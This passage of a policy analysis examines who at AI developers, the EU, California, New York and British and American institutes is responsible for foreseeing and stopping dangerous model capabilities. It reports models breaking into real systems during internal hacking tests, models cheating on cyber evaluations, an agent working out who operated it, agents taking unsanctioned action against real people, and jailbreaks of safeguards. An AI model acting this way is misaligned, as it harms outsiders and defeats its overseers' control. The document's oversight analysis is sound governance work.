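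The document also now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind", according to the commentary. This change could help, because a promise by the whole company covers the divisions that sell a model as well as the lab that builds it. But it also makes it easier for each division to assume that another is keeping the promise. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google does not appear to have written a separate framework for legal compliance, so its staff at least have only one set of rules to follow.

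The rules are weaker for models that only Google's own employees use. If a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, Google must reduce the risk of misuse before releasing it to outsiders, but not before using it internally or developing it further. Google must still protect the model against theft. Google's explanation is that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model.

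That is reasonable for dishonest employees, but the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests in which no employee was trying to do harm. Google partly addresses this with its tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Google must then periodically assess the risk from the model's own behaviour, including in "high-risk" internal uses. Its examples are building security infrastructure and automating AI research. They do not include testing a model's hacking skill, although the definition is broad enough to cover it.

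### Releases that ran ahead of the safety report

Two Gemini releases, in 2025 and 2026, give some idea of how the lab's safety work fits into Google's launches. On April 9, 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the document that should have described its safety testing. The omission apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at international AI safety summits. Google had called the release experimental. Later that month it published a short account of the model and reported that the model had not reached any critical level.

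The model therefore seems to have been within Google's own limits, and staff may have finished the important tests before the release. But Google evidently did not require a finished safety report before launch. Without that requirement, the people writing the report lose much of their influence over the launch, because they may be describing problems in a model that customers already have.

The current framework limits such exceptions. Google may skip the full assessment for "low-risk" releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function agrees. A model that anyone can try would be hard to describe as a "low-risk" release.

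Google handled Gemini 4 Argon more carefully in 2026. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported on September 30 that people defending computer systems would get the model first. General release followed on October 13. Defenders had those thirteen days to begin looking for flaws with the model, though large organisations often need more than two weeks to repair what they find. The framework supports this kind of staged release because it allows Google to consider the size of a release when judging the remaining risk.

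This time Google published safety information with the model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release, and two hours later Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on the model's safety and security. Koray Kavukcuoglu heads Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan has led its work on AI safety and alignment. The signatures show who answers publicly for the launch and for its safety, but not who could have stopped the launch.

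Google then released models faster. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, an average of twelve days apart. At this pace, deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment matters nearly as much as the assessment itself. If a full assessment took three weeks, staff would have to run overlapping assessments to keep up. They would have a strong practical reason to conclude that a new version was not different enough to need one.

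### Forecasts in 2024 and an index in 2026

Google DeepMind has also asked outsiders for forecasts. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison, Catt and colleagues tried new tests on the Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (acquiring resources and spreading copies of itself) and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about and change itself). They found no strong dangerous capabilities, but some early signs of them. They commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to estimate when AI systems would do well on such tests. The median dates fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability.

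For cybersecurity, that range has been right so far. Claude Mythos Preview and Astra both showed dangerous hacking skills in 2026, in the first half of the range. The other areas are harder to judge, because a model that can copy itself in a laboratory test may not be able to survive on the internet against people trying to remove it. A range of five calendar years is also hard to get wrong. Still, the forecast gave executives in 2024 good reason to have some safeguards ready by the following year.

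The exercise had two organisational advantages. The forecasters did not work for the lab, so they had no stake in a launch, and they were predicting results on tests that the lab had built. But it was a research project, and the 2026 framework neither requires Google to repeat it nor makes anyone responsible for forecasting.

Google DeepMind now tracks the overall pace of progress with an internal index of its models' capabilities. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the index had been rising at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

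The index matters because of how Google defines its critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower level when people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any given Google team researching how to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. Automating only one such team is not enough. Anthropic's equivalent allows up to five times the cost. Google may use information about its own progress, as well as tests of the model, to judge both levels, so a steady index is evidence that a model has not reached the lower one. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI research had not significantly accelerated from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

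Google DeepMind maintains the index itself, which makes Argon's score hard to interpret. A score above the trend could result from higher spending on the model or mark the start of an acceleration, and the lab that built Argon chose between those explanations. It could make that choice easier to check by publishing the score it expects from the planned computing power before training begins. If the model then scored much higher, the extra computing power could not be the whole explanation.

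On November 29, less than seven weeks after Argon's release, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu seemed to take a different view. Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, though he did not claim that the process runs without people.

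Both statements could be true. Three of the four models came out after Argon, and AI could be helping a great deal while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic's definition allows for this second possibility. But if the head of the lab believes that self-improvement is a major cause of recent gains, somebody should check again whether Google has reached the lower critical level. The framework allows for such a check at any time but does not specify who should request one.

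### Microsoft's board and the test in India

At Microsoft, the people testing a model and the people releasing it were once split between two companies. Microsoft's most capable models came from OpenAI, and the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve the release of OpenAI's most advanced models. The board could decide whether a model was released, unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which gives advice.

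In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose reported the test in *The New York Times* in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said he had been told that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

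According to Keach Hagey's account in *The Wall Street Journal* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by chance, when an employee asked one of them in passing whether they knew about it. The board had just met for several hours, and Sam Altman had not mentioned the breach.

The people running the test probably thought it was too small to need approval. Companies often test changes on a small share of users, and a board that had to approve every test would have little time for anything else. But a small test of an unreleased model may also be the first time a company sees how the model behaves with real people. Bing's odd behaviour in India was useful information months before Microsoft launched the new Bing publicly in February 2023 and the chatbot's hostile replies to some users made news around the world.

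This failure came before any of the three points at which OpenAI's later warnings failed, because the people with the power to refuse did not know there was a decision to make. Neither better tests nor a more powerful board would have helped. Microsoft and OpenAI could have set up the computers running the model so that they would not serve it to outside users until someone had recorded the board's consent. A product team that forgot to ask for consent, or chose not to, would then have been unable to release the model.

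Microsoft also set up a central AI red team in 2018, whose work Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Having tested a hundred products, the team can recognise a weakness it has seen elsewhere, which staff in a single product group could not. But it depends on those groups to bring it their products early enough. The red team looks for new kinds of failure, and other teams then measure how common they are and work on fixes, so no one acts on a finding until the red team has passed it on.

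In February 2025, Microsoft published a framework for its most capable models. Staff assess a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards, then send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. This is clearer than Google's "appropriate governance function" because it gives the decision to executives rather than an unspecified body. But the framework does not name the officers, and a delegate could be much closer to the product.

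Microsoft has recently paid more attention to stopping a model that is already running. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code that Microsoft published in September for its own models. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October, chief executive Satya Nadella argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web.

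These rules cover how a model should respond when someone tries to stop it. They are worth having because a model that resists shutdown would make every other safeguard less reliable. But in India, Microsoft's staff had started the test without asking permission, and the model was not resisting anyone. Rules for a model's behavior do not specify whose permission a product manager needs.

### Meta's senior decision-makers

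The same question matters more at Meta in one respect, because Meta has released many of its models as files that anyone can download. Its decision to release such a model is final, whereas a company that runs its models on its own computers can still withdraw one if a dangerous ability appears later.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from disasters, such as a cyberattack that compromises a well-defended company, and works backwards to the abilities that would make them possible. If a model would significantly help to bring about such a disaster but not fully enable it, Meta rates the model as high risk, restricts access to it and does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable the disaster, Meta stops development while it looks for ways to prevent this. Starting from disasters gives staff a reason to look for combinations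 of abilities that separate tests might miss, but it is less useful for finding an ability that nobody has yet connected with a disaster.

Internal and outside experts contribute to the risk assessment, and senior decision-makers at Meta review it and decide. The framework does not specify which posts these decision-makers hold, whether they also run the products that will use the model, or who the testers report to. For a downloadable model, it would be especially useful to know whether anyone outside the product organisation has to agree.

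Meta has tried to speed up its reviews of ordinary product changes. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. In most cases, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. But the result can only be correct if the team already knows what its product can do, so a surprising ability could easily go through as low risk. Meta's framework for frontier models is separate from these reviews but has the same difficulty.

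In 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was testing had reached real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar disclosures that year, so the problem affects developers with different structures. At all three companies, staff learned of the ability from something the model had already done. A large parent company has experienced security staff who can investigate such an event, but they may know little about how the lab runs its tests. At OpenAI, the incident responders did not know what another team had seen weeks earlier, and Meta, Google and Microsoft have many more teams that can fail to share such information.

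## What European and US law requires developers to assign

Until recently, each developer could decide who had to anticipate dangerous capabilities and whether to tell anyone outside the company. European and American lawmakers have begun to limit that freedom. The European Union goes furthest. It has detailed rules on which parts of a company should be responsible for what, and it requires developers to estimate when their models will become more dangerous. California and New York leave both matters largely to the company.

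The EU's AI Act is a binding law that requires developers of the most advanced models sold in the EU to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may also show compliance by other means. Independent experts drafted the Code's chapter on safety and security for the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it online. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. Meta declined, so it must obey the Act but has not accepted the Code's specific duties on responsibility and forecasting.

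### Four responsibilities under the Code

The Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing risk at every level of the company, and to describe the arrangement in their frontier safety framework. It distinguishes four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
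| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work and checking it, including doing assessments | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent council whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

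A company that follows this pattern is presumed to have met the duty. It may choose another arrangement that suits its structure, but then it has to show that the arrangement meets the duty.

The Code makes the head of research or products responsible for managing the risk, because that person can change how staff build and release a model. It assigns monitoring to someone who has no stake in a launch. OpenAI's merger of July 2026 fits this separation poorly, since the vice-president in charge of its safety teams also has a research role. Anthropic has a similar problem if its chief science officer is still the Responsible Scaling Officer. Either company could comply by giving the monitoring role to another executive, and may have done so without announcing it.

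Boards must also check whether the people with these responsibilities get "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule would have given OpenAI's directors a reason to ask what had happened to the computing power promised to the Superalignment team. But "appropriate" is hard to define, and a company can always argue that it has met the standard.

The Code also calls for signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. It lists signs of such a culture, including staff feeling able to challenge decisions and managers acting appropriately on internal reports. These signs are examples rather than separate requirements.

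Signatories have had little guidance on what this means in practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, came out on October 28, more than a year after the Code. It finds that the Code's definition of responsibilities needs more clarification than its provisions on resources or culture.

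### A forecast for each risk

The Code is also the only one of these sets of rules that requires a forecast. For each large-scale risk that a company divides into tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on estimates made with other developers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainty.

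METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a forecast might look like. METR wrote it as a template for developers to adapt and doesn't present it as an ideal policy. For cyberattacks, the company would fill in the probability of exceeding its current tier within a certain number of months, then the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for exceeding it. It would do the same for every other risk.

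Suppose a company fills in 3, 9 and 24 months, and needs six months to build safeguards for the next tier. Six months is halfway between the first two dates, so there is roughly a 30% chance that the ability will arrive before the safeguards, even if work starts today. An executive who sees only the middle estimate of nine months would think the company had three months to spare. The percentiles are therefore worth asking for, although a company can still choose them carelessly.

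A forecast also depends on where the company sets the tier. In August 2025, METR's example set one tier for AI research at projects that take human experts at least eight hours. METR raised this to 40 hours in its November version (METR, 2025). There may be good reasons for such a change, but it would make a company's forecast date later even if the company had learned nothing new about its models. Anyone checking these forecasts therefore has to compare the definitions as well as the dates.

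Forecasts can only cover risks that a company has already identified. For other risks, the Code requires open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Each model report must also describe how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months and how later models' abilities may differ. Together these provisions cover most of what OpenAI's Preparedness team was supposed to do in 2023, but they do not require the company to assign the forecasting or the open-ended testing to any one person.

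### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, responds to both the European Code and California's law. Its sixth section, which is less than a page long, covers who is responsible for managing risk. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks "for EU purposes". The section refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for further detail.

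The section therefore makes clear who oversees the risks, but not which executive owns them, who monitors that executive or who provides assurance to the board. The Irish board is also an odd choice for a company that trains its models in the United States. The Irish directors can presumably keep a model off the European market, but they are probably less able to stop a training run in California and would depend on colleagues there to tell them about a strange result.

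The next section, on changes to the framework, does name officers. The head of preparedness and the head of Safety Systems are among those who may propose a change, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. But the right to propose changes is only a small part of what the Code means by responsibility.

OpenAI's document contains no estimates of when its models will reach higher tiers, but it is only a public summary, so the company may have made some. Signatories must give the full version to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, within five business days of confirming it. But outsiders can't compare any forecasts OpenAI made with what happened, so they would not know whether the company had expected Astra's abilities to arrive in 2026 or in 2029.

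Astra also creates a problem for the next forecast. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and its description of the highest is very close to the critical level that OpenAI says Astra has reached. The Code requires at least one tier above what the model can do. If OpenAI has not yet written a fourth tier, it cannot estimate when a model will reach it, and its staff have no agreed description of what to watch for.

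### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "internal governance practices" for making sure that staff follow the framework. A developer could satisfy this by naming an officer or by describing a committee. The act does not require developers to predict when their models will become dangerous.

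The act does require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer whose framework says a particular officer must approve every internal release therefore breaks the law if anyone skips that step. Lawyers who want to protect the company will tend to prefer a framework that says only that a subsidiary is responsible for compliance, because it creates far fewer obligations to violate. OpenAI's published framework is close to this.

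SB 53 has stronger requirements for models that a company uses internally. The developer must explain how it manages the risk that such a model will get around its controls. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A regular summary gives someone in the company a reason to ask colleagues about problems before the next one is due, as the Preparedness team's monthly report was meant to do.

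Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test of hacking skill, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

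Under the European Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved. The Code defines reportable incidents more widely than the US rule and sets a shorter deadline, but both deadlines start only when the company finds out. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January, and the company did not notice it until August. Such a deadline would have put no pressure on it to look sooner.

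SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting, update whoever made a report every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer outside the safety teams may not qualify, even though such engineers are often the first to see something strange. Other whistleblower laws might protect them, but mainly if the company has broken a law.

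New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of the text with wording close to California's. The amended act does not require developers to name the owner of a risk or to make a forecast. It gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, a shorter deadline than California's, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

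### Enforcement and the scientific panel

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model, order its recall and impose fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedures, in force since August 10, for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in a fine.

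The AI Office has few staff for this work. Agence Europe reported before its enforcement powers began that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit. They also warned in 2025 that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, because its staff were always working to urgent deadlines, and they proposed a foresight unit. At least at that time, the regulator that receives developers' forecasts had no one assigned to make its own.

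A panel of 60 independent scientists can partly make up for this. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert may lead to measures ranging from requests for documents to an evaluation of the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former readiness adviser, is a member of the panel.

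The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Any panel member may start preparing an alert, but a majority of the panel must vote for it, which means 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to act or close the alert, starting only once it has all the information it wants. Most employees of AI developers can't count on a deadline this good when they report a problem. However, the AI Office pays panel members only for tasks it has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative do so in their spare time. They may also need confidential information to make a convincing case, but they can ask for it only with the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse.

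Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had intended to rely on these alerts during the year before its own powers began. But it did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, ten months into that year, and the Commission has announced no alert since. The European Commission page on the panel, updated on November 5, mentions a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records a regular meeting on November 23, the first in person. The panel could have sent an unpublished alert, but there is no sign that it has.

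The AI Office has opened its first inquiries. On October 14, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was looking into the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had volunteered documents that the office judged insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not mention who inside the companies had known about the problems or had the authority to stop the tests.

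Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg as reporting that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models got out during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about internal tests, where developers had several of their worst surprises of 2026.

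### Evaluators inside the company

Two American proposals from late 2026 would put outsiders where those tests take place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require evaluators inside the leading developers, risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside those developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations".

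The best reason for this is that someone who works on site can see things that never get into a report. An evaluator who could read every team's records might have connected the message board that one OpenAI team saw in May with the compromise that others were handling in July. They also don't depend on the company for a promotion, and can tell a regulator about a warning that executives have set aside.

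An evaluator who works inside a developer still depends on its employees to explain which of millions of records matter, and may come to see things as they do. Resident evaluators would also add to the number of people who could leak unreleased models. Staffing would be difficult too, because placing six evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 people, nearly as many as the EU's whole evaluation unit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Large developers can afford resident evaluators more easily than small ones, although a rule could exempt companies whose models are far from the frontier.

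Another problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling about every six months, it would grow about eightfold in that time. OpenAI's voluntary arrangement with four outside organisations has already begun, but the company can end it, which it could not do with evaluators required by law.

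### Owners whom nobody has to heed

If OpenAI had followed the Code's preferred arrangement when two employees warned its executives about poor monitoring of tests, an executive with no research or product to run would have been responsible for checking the company's risk work. The employees could have written to that person, who would have had less reason to put the release schedule first. But the executive who owned the risk could have continued the tests over the monitoring executive's objection, because the Code gives the monitoring executive no veto.

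A board committee could have intervened if somebody had told it about the dispute, but the assurance that the Code requires for the board covers whether the company's procedures are adequate, not particular disputes. Before a release, the company must also explain to the AI Office how it decided to go ahead, but it does not have to list the people who disagreed, so it can meet both requirements and still ignore a correct warning.

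Giving the monitoring executive a veto would deal with some of these cases, but it would cause delays whenever that person was wrong. A lighter rule would require whoever owns the risk to answer each serious warning in writing by a fixed date and send the board a copy. California already requires something close to this for anonymous reports from safety staff, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. Extending it to signed warnings, and to any employee who sees a model do something unexpected, would take little extra effort. The risk owner could still reject a warning, but the directors would know in time to overrule the decision.

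## The British and American government AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading developers' models, often before release, to find out what they can do. Their staff have no launch date to meet, so they avoid the main conflict of interest that testers inside a company face. But they depend on developers for access, and neither body can stop a release. The American government did force a developer to withdraw two models in June 2026, but the order came from a cabinet secretary, after a warning from one of the developer's investors.

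### From a taskforce to an institute

The British government set up a taskforce on the most capable AI models in 2023, under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. That November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A finding would therefore normally go through the department's ministers before it reached the prime minister.

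In 2025 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's adviser on AI. This helps when a finding is urgent, because someone who understands the test can explain it to the prime minister in person. But the connection lapses if she leaves either job. Hogarth's reporting line came with the post, so a successor would have inherited it.

### What the institute gets to test

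Britain's AI Security Institute had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, according to its progress reports. Late that year, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The British institute expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it agreed with Microsoft to work on tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards. It also attacks the monitors that developers use to watch their own models, and it published early lessons from this work on July 23, 2026.

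Developers give all this access voluntarily, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand it by law. A developer that disliked a result could offer the institute less next time. But developers may show more to testers who can't punish them, and they benefit if those testers find a fault before a criminal does.

No single team at the institute seems to be responsible for forecasting and scanning. Its cyber researchers project trends from their own test results. Other staff interviewed experts about what still stops AI from automating most mental work, and a May 2026 report examined how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems.

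Some of the institute's tests are closer to exploring without a checklist. In April 2026, staff described putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In August, the institute reported that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

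### Two years of measurements

For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first general overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, after testing more than 30 models. The report aggregates the results, so readers can follow the trend but cannot easily tell how a particular developer's model did.

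| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks completed that take an expert an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in 2025 |
| Success in simplified tests of self-replication | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
| Time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | About 10 minutes | More than 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

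A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a whole class of forbidden requests. The last row is therefore good news, although the institute found weaknesses in every system's safeguards it tested. In chemistry and biology, the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at advising on laboratory experiments that had gone wrong.

The report also estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete on its own was doubling about every eight months. By the spring of 2026, the institute had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Doubling every eight months means task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year. If the doubling time falls to four months, it grows eightfold. Models would then reach in about six months the level that a ministry planning for the slower rate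 expected in a year.

In July 2026, the institute compared models that anyone can download with closed models, which run only on the developer's computers. The best downloadable models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. When the institute finds a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model, governments and other defenders therefore have perhaps half a year before something similar is available to everyone, including people no developer can cut off.

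The institute has also published reasons to be careful with its own numbers. Testers usually cap how much computing power an agent may use, and when the institute raised those caps, its estimates of what models could do and how fast they were improving changed. A low cap can hide an ability that a well-funded attacker would find. The institute also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and undetected cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. But staff who have tested models from several developers are better placed to notice both problems than a company that tests only its own.

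### What became of the Mythos Preview result

The institute's most prominent test of 2026 was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. In April, the institute reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks and continued progress on shorter hacking exercises. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

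Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Mythos Preview result changed anyone's plans. Anthropic had announced its restrictions before the institute published, although the company may have seen earlier results in private. The institute was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, on how defenders could use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. That work did not depend on a minister's decision about the model.

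The institute's test was probably most useful as confirmation of Anthropic's claims. Such an announcement also advertises the model, so officials may reasonably wonder whether the developer is exaggerating. After the test, British ministers no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word, but the decision about the release still belonged to Anthropic, an American company.

### The American centre inside the Commerce Department

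The American counterpart, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a presentation by NIST (2025). CAISI became the AI industry's main point of contact in the government.

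Under its new mission, the centre still does testing, but for a narrower purpose. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign AI systems and represents the United States against foreign regulation of American technology that the government considers burdensome. The name in that page's title is another new one, which NIST was using by late November 2026.

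A focus on demonstrable risks protects developers from speculative complaints, but an ability that nobody has yet demonstrated may not get any attention until it appears. OpenAI's five conditions for tracking an ability have the same weakness.

The centre relies on agreements with developers, as the British institute does. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The terms gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The centre had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit its new mission. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

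Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. The refusal offers no protection if someone steals the model or finds a jailbreak.

The centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists in AI and national security. They may take part in tests and regularly give feedback. This is useful because a specialist from another agency might recognise that an odd result would help someone build a weapon, which a commerce official might miss. Neither the taskforce nor the centre has the authority to decide whether a model is released.

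Its leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns left as director in the spring of 2026 after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report that MeriTalk cites. Chris Fall took over in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 20 that Fall was resigning and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime. The White House had some reason to worry that a director might favour a former employer, but excluding people who have worked for a developer leaves few candidates who know the most capable models well.

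On paper, the centre is well placed. Its director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick also oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. His office therefore has both the department's knowledge of what models can do and its strongest power over them.

### An order that put others in charge

*The Many Open Questions*, Conner's (2026) analysis for Lawfare, describes the arrangement that emerged that summer as a de facto licensing system. The Trump administration had not published the framework behind it. Conner points out that this left unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

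The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the tasks the order created and the agencies responsible for each. Officials had until August 1 to design a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary early-access arrangement. The arrangement would give the government 30 days to examine a new model before the developer gave it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

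The order puts the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, in charge of this work. According to IAPS, an AI policy think tank, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the national cyber director and others. The Commerce Department already had a centre that had tested dozens of models before the order, but its part in designing the process is limited to being consulted through NIST.

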